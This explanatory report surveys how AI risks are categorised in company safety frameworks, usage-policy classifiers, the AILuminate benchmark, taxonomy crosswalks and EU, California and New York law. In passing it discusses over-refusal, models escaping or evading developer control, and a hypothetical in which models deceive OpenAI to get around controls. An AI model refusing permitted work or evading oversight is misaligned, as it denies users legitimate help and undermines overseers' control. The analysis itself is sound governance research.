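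Relative tiers can also overstate danger. In a year when even the best models are harmless, a model that equals them would be L3. This does little damage, because the red-line analysis should quickly show that the model is far from the line. At L2 and L3, the comparison with other models mainly determines how closely DeepSeek examines a model, and the red line sets an absolute limit. The scale is weakest at L1, which has no red-line analysis. DeepSeek could fix this by requiring one for any L1 model once the strongest open-weight model is near the line.

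Anthropic also allows itself to argue that its models add little to risks that other companies' models already pose, but it attaches conditions. It says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. These conditions make it harder for the company to use the comparison quietly, though they don't make the comparison more accurate.

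### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Most thresholds describe something a model can do. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can instead depend on how fast the whole field, or at least the company's part of it, is progressing.

Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research. The acceleration counts as dramatic if the company observes or expects progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

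"Double" is easy to misread here because the gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently:

3 × 3 = 9.

A doubled rate means achieving two normal years of progress in one:

9 × 9 = 81.

So the threshold in this example is an 81-fold gain in a year, which means the usual 9-fold gain now takes six months. Doubling the 9 would give only an 18-fold gain, well short of the threshold.

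If automation couldn't speed up the supply of chips, computing power in this example would still grow 3-fold, so algorithms would have to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3) in a year. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity isn't the same as doubling progress. One reason is that researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers.

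In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. For example, progress might have fallen to a 3-fold gain a year without AI tools but stayed at 9-fold with them. AI would then have doubled the rate, since a 9-fold gain is two 3-fold gains (3 × 3 = 9), but the overall pace would be no faster than before. The choice is defensible, but it means AI could be doing a large share of the research while the company remains below the threshold. The first situation, in which models could replace the research staff, would cover only the extreme version of this.

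On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It announced this in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The policy allows this because it says "observe or expect". The wording is reasonable because a company that waited to observe a full year at the doubled rate would, in the example above, already have made an 81-fold gain, and safeguards take time to build. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its AI development. But an expectation is much harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. A company could also expect rapid progress for reasons that have little to do with safety, such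 as wanting to impress investors, and this concern is greater when the announcement appears in a share prospectus.

It isn't obvious which models the declaration covers. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. But the threshold is based on a company's rate of progress over a period of time, so someone has to decide which of its models have crossed it. 刘 reports that Anthropic has since postponed the initial training of its next generation of models from November to January to gain more time for safeguards.

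### A proposal for a government scale

Every scale described so far was written by a company that applies it to its own products. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned US policy paper, proposes that the government set the levels instead. It says AI has no common scale, and argues that without one regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them, and courts will struggle to decide who is liable.

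Under the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would work with the Department of Energy's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. The scale is based on biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories.

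The nuclear comparison is less helpful than it looks because the hazard from an AI model is harder to measure. Inspectors can measure how much radioactive material is in a building, but the agencies would have to infer a model's hazard from tests, which may miss capabilities that appear only with better prompts. Safeguards that suit today's models may also be wrong for next year's, which is the difficulty that led Anthropic away from fixed levels.

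The proposal would also place teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to test whether the safeguards match the risk. The examiners could notice if a fixed list went out of date. They could also judge a company's safety arguments without depending on the company for their jobs, which would provide the independent judge that Anthropic's approach needs and mostly lacks.

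The July break-in at Hugging Face would be a good test of the scale. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity, but the damage occurred during an internal evaluation. Government levels that tied their main safeguards to release would not have prevented it.

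## Categories for everyday misuse and harm

Danger levels apply to a few severe risks, but most harmful requests to chatbots involve much smaller harms, such as an insulting poem about a colleague or a way into an ex-partner's phone. Developers handle these through usage policies and the categories derived from them.

The simplest usage policies are lists of subjects. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) reproduces an early content policy for DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, with eleven headings that include hate, spam and "public and personal health". The health heading covered the treatment and prevention of disease, so a literal reading would bar a school nurse from requesting a poster of children washing their hands. Such a list is easy to write and understand, but it treats harmless and harmful pictures of a subject alike.

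### From a rule to a refusal

To enforce a rule on millions of requests, a developer needs a classifier, a program that sorts requests or answers into categories. The classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. The rule's meaning can shift at every step of this process.

Suppose a charity wants a poster that shows a person's healed scars above a helpline number. Google's policy forbids using its tools to "facilitate self-harm", which the poster plainly doesn't do. But *SafeVision* (2025), which describes an image classifier, merges Google's rule with OpenAI's and Adobe's into one category for all images that "depict or promote" self-harm. The poster arguably depicts it, so the merged category introduces an error before anyone labels an image.

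A developer can also fail to write a rule at all. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Next, people label examples. The AILuminate benchmark has an automatic evaluator that judges chatbots' answers, and its makers have described how they trained it. According to Ghosh and colleagues, three raters marked each sampled answer as violating the standard or not, and the majority decided. If each rater is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong in

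3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8% of cases.

That is a big improvement, but it depends on the raters making different mistakes. If all three read "depict" too strictly, they will unanimously reject the charity's poster. The improvements Ghosh and colleagues suggest include clearer guidelines and more frequent meetings with raters.

The trained classifier gives a probability that an answer breaks the rule, and somebody has to choose the cut-off. AILuminate's makers adjust theirs using entropy, a measure of how undecided the classifier is:

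H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the two possible verdicts, safe and unsafe. With logarithms to base 2, a classifier split 50–50 has an entropy of 1, and one 99% sure has an entropy of about 0.08. Low-entropy verdicts are more likely to be right, so the makers can tune how strictly the evaluator treats the doubtful ones. They chose to miss as few violations as possible, so the evaluator wrongly flags many safe answers.

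A strict cut-off is a bigger problem in a live product because nearly all requests there are innocent. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests break a rule, and the classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the innocent ones. It flags 950 requests correctly and 9,990 wrongly (1% of 999,000), so about 91% of the flagged requests are innocent.

The developer's response to a flag therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company can add instructions that steer the model's answer, stop the answer entirely, warn the user, or close the account. Steering 9,990 innocent conversations towards caution does little damage, but closing 9,990 accounts would do serious harm. Sometimes a notice is enough. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with outside experts to learn when Claude might give outdated information, then added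 a banner that sent people to an authoritative source on voting.

A good rule can also fail at enforcement. xAI's terms prohibit uses that compromise child safety, and the company has said it will suspend people who make sexual images of children. Yet Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) report in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* that users of xAI's Grok chatbot produced at least 20,000 sexualised images of women and children between 25 December 2025 and mid-January.

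Open-weight models lack most of this machinery. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists the penalties in several licences, including termination for Llama 4 and restricted use for DeepSeek's models. But a developer that can't monitor a model's use will rarely know when to apply them.

### How much companies' lists overlap

In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared 16 policies from nine AI developers, which they grouped into 13 sets, and eight government policies from the EU, the US and China. They left out frontier safety frameworks because they wanted to study what companies forbid their customers to do. They went through every line by hand, without language models, which might have invented entries.

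Zeng and colleagues turned sentences from company policies into categories. For example, OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it. Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession, and also mentioned accounting and government services. Zeng and colleagues recorded legal, medical and financial advice as risks that the policies shared, and the other two fields as risks that only Google had named. They placed all five under "advice in heavily regulated industries", which is part of "operational misuses" within "system and operational risks". The finished hierarchy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories from top to bottom.

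The figure of 314 makes the list look more varied than it is. The team combined every discriminatory act with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as age and religion, which gave 60 categories. It combined privacy violations with types of data in the same way and got 72. These 132 categories make up 42% of the total. Adding a twenty-first characteristic would create three more categories even if no one had discovered a new danger.

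Only four of the 45 third-level categories appeared in every company's policies: privacy violations, types of sensitive data, harassment, and other unlawful activities. Even within these, the wording varied. The harassment category contains 11 terms, from bullying to doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and no policy included more than six. No company mentioned the disempowerment of workers, a category taken from a 2023 White House order.

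A company with a short list isn't necessarily careless. Mistral, for instance, relied on a general ban on illegal content instead of naming particular harms to society. DeepSeek had some of the widest coverage, but wider coverage isn't always better. Zeng and colleagues point out that some Chinese categories, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship.

These counts describe policies from early 2024, and companies often rewrite their policies. OpenAI appears twice in the study because it had just replaced its policy, dropping an explicit category for military uses. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) nevertheless uses the hierarchy to organise a safety benchmark.

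Davidson and colleagues made a more recent count, using the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Again, only four of their 15 categories appeared in all five companies' terms. These were illegal activities, violence and hate, child safety, and abuse of the platform itself, for example by getting round a ban. Anthropic's terms covered all 15 and xAI's covered seven. The comparison favours Anthropic and OpenAI, because the researchers took their categories from those two companies' headings. Only Anthropic and OpenAI specifically prohibited developing weapons, although a general ban on illegal activity would cover much of that.

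Four out of 15 is a larger share than four out of 45, but this doesn't show that companies have converged, because Davidson and colleagues' categories are broader. Two policies are more likely to match on "illegal activities" than on a particular kind of fraud.

### AILuminate's hazards and grades

AILuminate gives developers a common list to test against. It divides its 12 hazards into three groups:

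- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Nonphysical:** nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, and privacy.
- **Contextual:** sexual content and specialised advice, which are harmless in some products, so a developer can leave them out where they don't apply.

These headings resemble the DALL·E list but are defined differently. An answer may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. The rule for child sexual exploitation is stricter and also prohibits descriptions.

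A chatbot's score is the percentage of its answers that violate the standard. Ghosh and colleagues divide this by the score of a reference system, which they build from the two best-scoring models that are small (under 15 billion parameters) and relatively open. They use the worse of those two models' scores, so at least two such models always earn a Good or better. If the reference system violated the standard in 2% of 12,000 answers, or 240 times, the grades would work like this:

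| Violating answers | Share | Ratio to reference | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1% | 0.05 | Excellent |
| 96 | 0.8% | 0.4 | Very Good |
| 216 | 1.8% | 0.9 | Good |
| 480 | 4% | 2 | Fair |
| 720 | 6% | 3 | Poor |

Only Excellent has a fixed threshold, at 0.1%. The other grades depend on the reference, so a chatbot's grade can fall without any change in its behaviour. If the reference improved to 1%, the chatbot at 1.8% would go from Good to Fair.

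Ghosh and colleagues argue that the evaluator's false flags on safe answers have limited effect on grades, because they inflate the reference system's score too. This is only partly reassuring, because any false flags will make good systems look more alike than they are. Take a hypothetical evaluator that catches every violation but also flags 2% of safe answers. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 0.5% would score about 2.5%, and a reference with a true rate of 2% would score about 4%. The true ratio is 0.25, which is Very Good, but the measured ratio is about 0.63, which is only Good. A perfect chatbot would score 2% and could never be graded Excellent.

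MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English results for 15 systems from 2024, none of which earned an Excellent. Four were Very Good, including two versions of Claude 3.5, eight were Good, two were Fair and one was Poor. Mistral Large was Fair by itself and Good with a filter on its output, so a buyer needs to know which version a grade refers to. All of these systems are now old, so the table is little help for choosing among the leading models of late 2026.

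A trial version in Chinese rated three systems Very Good, ten Good and two Fair, without naming them. MLCommons left out models from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia because the companies either prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit their results. If companies that expect poor grades are more likely to refuse, the published grades will be better than those of the market as a whole.

AILuminate's ordinary prompts imitate people with bad intentions or in distress, but not people skilled at manipulating chatbots. A newer test adds deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's HAI institute, finds that these attempts lowered nearly every system's score, sometimes by a full grade or more. A grade of "Good" on the ordinary test is therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot's safeguards will withstand a determined user.

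### Anthropic's five kinds of harm

A developer can also classify harms by how they affect people. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) lists five kinds of impact: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and individual autonomy (people's freedom to make their own decisions). For each one, the company considers how likely the harm is, how many people and which groups it would affect, and how long it would last. It also considers its cause, how much the technology would contribute, and whether the company could feasibly reduce the harm.

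Anthropic applies the harm framework when it writes and enforces its usage policy, which lists prohibited uses. It describes the framework as a "structured lens" and not a formal grading system, so it publishes no weights and calculates no total score.

When Anthropic was preparing to let Claude operate a computer, it looked at what could go wrong with particular kinds of software. Someone could use Claude's access to a banking site to commit fraud, or its access to email to send phishing messages. Each message might look harmless, so Anthropic developed a method that summarises individual interactions and then looks for patterns across an account. A list of forbidden topics would probably have missed such misuse, since sending an email isn't a forbidden topic.

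Anthropic also used the framework to reconsider how Claude handles ambiguous requests, and says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals as a result. It says that strong safeguards stayed in place but gives no comparable figure for harmful answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from better judgement and how much from a looser standard.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* has 809 measures of physical, psychological and social effects on people, which an AI judge applies to simulated conversations. The judge's agreement with human experts was respectable for such subtle questions. The majority of a group of experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.667, about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

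### A novelist asks about poison

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot how her villain would slowly poison her husband without his doctor suspecting anything.

Under a strictly topic-based scheme, a chatbot that refuses requests about violence would also refuse a student who asked why so many Victorian murderers used poison. But it might fully answer a poisoner who posed as a worried carer and asked about dangerous combinations of medicines, because the request looks like a health question.

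Under a harm-based scheme, the developer would start with the physical harm, which is a death and can't be undone. The likelihood is low, since most people who say they are writing a novel probably are, although anyone can say so. The technology's contribution varies within the same answer. Any crime novel can teach a reader how a villain takes over the cooking, or how a husband's tiredness passes for overwork, but a specific substance, a dose and a way to get it undetected would be real help to a murderer. The novel works just as well without those details, so the chatbot writes the scene and leaves them out. If the user had mentioned earlier that she hates her own husband, the likelihood would be higher and the chatbot should be much more careful.

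Under the topic-based scheme, the chatbot helps neither the novelist nor the poisoner, while under the harm-based one it writes the scene for either of them but leaves out the recipe. The harm-based scheme seems clearly better here, but it has drawbacks. Two reviewers could disagree about how much detail is too much, and the novelist can't look up in advance what the chatbot will do. A patient user could also spread the question over twenty messages that each look harmless.

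Ghosh and colleagues' guidelines lead to much the same answer, even though the request falls under violent crimes in AILuminate. Characters in a story may say things that a chatbot may not say to a user, but the chatbot must not supply uncommon knowledge that enables a crime, including by assembling public facts into a plan. The most important distinction is therefore whether a category's rule concerns a subject or an effect, and a category called "violent crimes" can contain either kind of rule.

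AILuminate scores the helpful answer and the refusal the same, though, because neither violates the standard. A chatbot that refused all 12,000 prompts would qualify for a grade of Excellent. Developers who rely on the benchmark also need a measure of unnecessary refusals, because otherwise they have an incentive to build chatbots that refuse the novelist.

Bans on whole subjects still make sense where almost any answer would be harmful and hardly anyone has a legitimate need for one, as with sexual material about children. Poison is different, because novelists, students and worried parents ask about it far more often than murderers do.

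### Crosswalks

A company that has sorted its chatbot's bad answers under one taxonomy may need to report them under another. It can do this with a crosswalk, a table that matches categories across taxonomies. IBM offers one in AI Atlas Nexus, a software library that held 556 risks in November 2025. The risks come from sources including IBM's own Risk Atlas, the MIT AI Risk Repository, AILuminate, and a list of generative AI risks from the US standards institute NIST.

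The library has five kinds of match. An exact match means that two categories cover the same thing, as IBM's and NIST's categories for environmental impact do. A close match means that they cover nearly the same thing. A broad match points to a wider category and a narrow match to a more specific one. For example, IBM's "evasion attack" has NIST's "information security" as a broad match. A related match means only that the two categories are connected in some way.

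IBM's category "toxic output" covers hateful, abusive, profane or obscene content, including bullying. It has no exact match in the other taxonomies, but it has two close matches in NIST's categories for dangerous, violent or hateful content and for obscene, degrading or abusive content. Its related matches include AILuminate's categories for violent crimes and sex-related crimes but, oddly, not the one for hate.

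Even if IBM added that link, the two categories would only partly overlap. AILuminate's hate category covers content that demeans people for personal characteristics such as religion. It allows insults about someone's profession, so "Lawyers are vermin" could be acceptable under AILuminate but count as toxic output under IBM's category.

Suppose a company has labelled 100 answers as toxic output. Thirty demean a religious group, 50 are other kinds of insult, and 20 are merely obscene. Reporting all 100 as hate would more than triple the true figure, while reporting none because "toxic output" and "hate" don't match exactly would hide 30 real cases.

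Following a chain of matches makes this worse, because the differences accumulate. "Toxic output" is a close match for NIST's dangerous, violent or hateful content, which has IBM's "harmful code generation" as a narrow match. Each link is defensible, but a program that followed both could treat a swear word and dangerous software as versions of the same risk.

Crosswalks are still useful for finding categories that might correspond, and a related match can show a tester where to look next. Using them to convert counts is much riskier. A company that kept the original answers can have people relabel them under the new definitions, but if it kept only the totals, it can't tell which of the 100 answers were hate.

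## Categories and publication duties in law

A company can change its own risk categories at any time, but not those set by law. Legal categories also affect what the public learns, because a duty to publish usually applies to a defined kind of risk. For the most advanced models, the main texts are the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

### Uses and models in the EU

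The best-known categories in the AI Act rank uses of AI by risk. The Act bans some uses, such as rating people's social behaviour and treating them unfairly as a result. High-risk uses, such as screening job applications, carry heavy duties that include risk management and human oversight. The main duty for a customer-service chatbot is to make clear that it is a machine. Most other uses, such as spam filtering, carry no special duties. A firm could use one language model to screen applications, answer customers and filter spam, and each use would fall into a different category.

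This ranking doesn't help much with dangers that a model poses regardless of its use. A model that can help design a pathogen has that ability even when a customer uses it to filter spam. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with systemic risk, which is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

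Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Code of Practice as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that developers can use to show they comply with these rules, though they may comply in other ways. The rules took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

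The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's chapter on safety and security, along with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. A fixed threshold is easy to check, but over time it no longer distinguishes the most advanced models from the rest.

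### Four named risks and a search for others

A developer that follows the Code must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
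- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort beliefs or behaviour strategically, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks. It first lists candidates under five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, non-human welfare and the concentration of power. The developer then examines the nature of each candidate and its possible sources, which include 14 capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and 10 propensities, such as a tendency to make things up. On that basis it decides which candidates are systemic and writes scenarios for how each of those could come about.

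Dependence on a companion chatbot would be on the first list, since public mental health is one of the examples. It would also have one of the characteristics that count towards a systemic risk, because it grows with the number of users. But a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, and people can become attached to an ordinary chatbot, so a developer could fairly drop the risk. The search initially covers far more than the four named risks, but this requirement removes many of the slow, everyday harms it identifies.

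For each of the four named risks, the Code requires the developer to define measurable tiers based at least partly on capability, including one that the model hasn't reached. For any other risk, the developer may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this rule because the Code makes no exception for named risks that are hard to measure. The Code is voluntary, so departing from it doesn't necessarily violate the Act.

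The Commission's AI Office receives the developer's full, unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. The public gets summaries of the framework and of the report on each model, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine its safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as a reference model that has already been through the process. The Code doesn't specify who judges whether a summary is necessary, which leaves the developer a lot of discretion.

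### California's definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. Its definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has numerical bounds. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's model must contribute materially to one of these outcomes in a single incident:

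- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it

The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

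These conditions on conduct matter as much as the numbers. If someone used a model to persuade many people to stop taking an essential medicine, far more than 50 might die, yet the case might meet none of the three conditions. The EU Code would treat it as harmful manipulation.

The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies.

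Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. The company chooses the thresholds. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It sends assessments of internal use confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

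A company may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers should therefore at least learn that something is missing, and an investigator can later compare the published and unredacted versions. The EU Code's rule on summaries doesn't require developers to explain what they removed.

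The maximum civil penalty is $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025). That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the full duties, so the law probably relies more on publicity than on fines. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, which makes the published framework somewhat binding.

Outsiders have had little official information about how the law worked in its first year. Companies' incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first annual summary of them, with names removed, isn't due until 2027.

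### New York's final version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

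The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including its bounds, and allows the same redactions. It adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as loss of property. Otherwise, a model that did modest damage could pass $1 billion in losses just because investors panicked.

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
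|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the public gets | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | The framework, and summaries of risk assessments for new models | As in California |
| Permitted removals | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets; material affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security; whatever other laws require | As in California |
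| Deadline for reporting an incident to the authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. New York also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years and pay the cost of supervision. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the office can make rules. The two states' laws could therefore diverge again, even though their definitions now match.

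Both laws also face federal pressure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an order President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". New York still finished its law more than three months later.

### NIST's list of twelve

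NIST has an official list that is much broader than any of these definitions, but it creates no duties. Its AI 600-1 profile, from July 2024, applies NIST's general guidance on managing AI risk to generative AI and names twelve risks:

- information or capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, or confidently stated falsehoods
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
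- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human–AI configuration, which includes overreliance and emotional attachment
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security, which includes help with hacking
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems with parts and data from other suppliers

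A company can ignore the list or use only part of it, and the list doesn't require anyone to publish anything. NIST wrote the profile under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Revoking the order did not withdraw the profile, but an official taxonomy can evidently change with the government even if the risks stay the same, since the administration's AI Action Plan that July called for NIST to revise the underlying guidance to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

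The list may be broad partly because it has no legal force. NIST could include emotional attachment to chatbots without deciding how much is too much, whereas a legislator who sets a penalty for a category has to specify a threshold.

### Forty deaths and a thousand frauds

Two hypothetical cases illustrate the effect of the category boundaries. In one, a single event involving an advanced model kills 40 people. In the other, criminals use a model to commit 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each, totaling $2 billion.

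The 40 deaths alone fall short of the threshold in California and New York, which is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined. Another 11 serious injuries would be enough, as would more than $1 billion in property damage, if the model's conduct also fits the definition. Brookings' summary of SB 53 mentions only deaths, so a reader who relied on it would wrongly leave out the injuries.

Whether deaths must be reported also depends on their cause. Both states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include any loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. If the model escaped its operators' control and caused one death, the developer would have to report it. If it instead helped a terrorist make a nerve agent that killed 40 people, the developer would have to report only if a catastrophic risk had "materialized". The text doesn't settle whether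 it had. One could argue that it had because the same weapon might have killed 400 people in a busier station, or that it hadn't because 40 deaths are below the legal threshold.

The frauds fall outside the state definitions because each loss counts separately, as under OpenAI's similar definition, and $2 million is far below the threshold. Also, if human criminals ran the scheme and only used the model to write their letters, the model wasn't acting without oversight. The definitions might apply if one AI agent had run all 1,000 frauds by itself. Theft by false pretence is on the list of conduct, and a prosecutor could call the whole campaign one incident, because neither law defines "incident".

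The EU Code sets no numerical threshold for systemic risk, and its reporting rules cover much smaller harms. A developer should report any death its model led to, even indirectly, within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement. It has 15 days to report serious harm to property, and it may combine similar incidents in one report. A fraud of $2 million would probably qualify. It is less certain that the frauds also amount to a systemic risk, since a thousand victims may not be a "large population" and ordinary models can also write convincing letters.

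| | One event, 40 deaths | 1,000 frauds, $2 billion in total |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (California, New York) | Not on deaths alone | No, unless they count as one incident and the model acted without oversight |
| Critical safety incident (California, New York) | Yes if loss of control caused the deaths, otherwise doubtful | Probably not |
| Serious incident (EU Code) | Yes | Probably |
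| Systemic risk (EU Code) | Depends on how the model contributed | Possibly, as manipulation or a risk to economic security |
| Use tiers (EU AI Act) | Depends on what the system was for | Possibly a banned use, as harmful deception |
| NIST's twelve risks | Listed if it involved, for example, a chemical weapon, but no duty follows | Partly covered, but no duty follows |

The state laws would therefore miss the larger financial loss while catching a single incident that cost $1.1 billion. This is because a developer can plan for one enormous event but can't easily know that losses to a thousand strangers are connected. The EU avoids the gap by asking for many more reports, and someone at the AI Office has to notice the pattern in them.

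The July break-in at Hugging Face shows the same difference. There is no sign that it injured anyone or cost close to $1 billion. In California, it would therefore be a critical safety incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks.

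### Whether companies' lists follow the law

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the EU's safety chapter might help shape expectations of AI developers around the world. The clearest example so far is OpenAI, which lists harmful manipulation in the framework it wrote to meet legal requirements but not in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still has no row for manipulation or cyberattack, so a company can evidently keep a main list that differs from the legal one.

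Templates may spread legal categories further. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* is a sample policy for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the third draft of the EU Code and secondarily on METR's comparison of existing company policies. A later version (2025) uses the Code's four risks as its primary categories. A small developer that starts from this template will inherit the EU's list by default.

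Company practice has also influenced the law. In SB 53, California's legislature found that publishing a framework was already an industry practice among the major developers. The EU Code's drafters took "international approaches" into account when they chose the four risks. Some of the agreement between law and company policy must therefore come from lawmakers copying companies.

DeepSeek's four risk domains are nearly the same as the EU's. The main difference is that DeepSeek's list, as Yicai Global reports it, covers chemical and biological risks but not radiological and nuclear ones. The descriptions are close too. 刘 describes loss of control as the risk that people may lose the ability to reliably guide, modify or shut down a model, which is almost exactly the EU's definition. DeepSeek also calls these risks "systemic". Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026),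 an independent evaluation commissioned by DeepSeek and published a week earlier, used the same term.

DeepSeek's red-line categories resemble the EU's, but that alone doesn't establish that DeepSeek copied them. ChinaTechNews names a Chinese source for the categories, a risk management framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The EU Code calls for public summaries where necessary, whereas DeepSeek has promised to explain in the model card for each future release which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish the model.

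## How well taxonomies cover and sort real risks

Companies and lawmakers increasingly use the same risk categories, but a widely shared list can still leave risks out or have categories so vague that two careful people classify the same event differently. Researchers know a fair amount about the first problem and much less about the second.

### How much the average framework covers

Slattery and colleagues compared the frameworks in the MIT repository with their own list of 24 risk subdomains. The frameworks cover 8 subdomains on average, with a range of 1 to 20. AI welfare appears in only 3% of the frameworks, and risks from several AI systems interacting appear in 7%.

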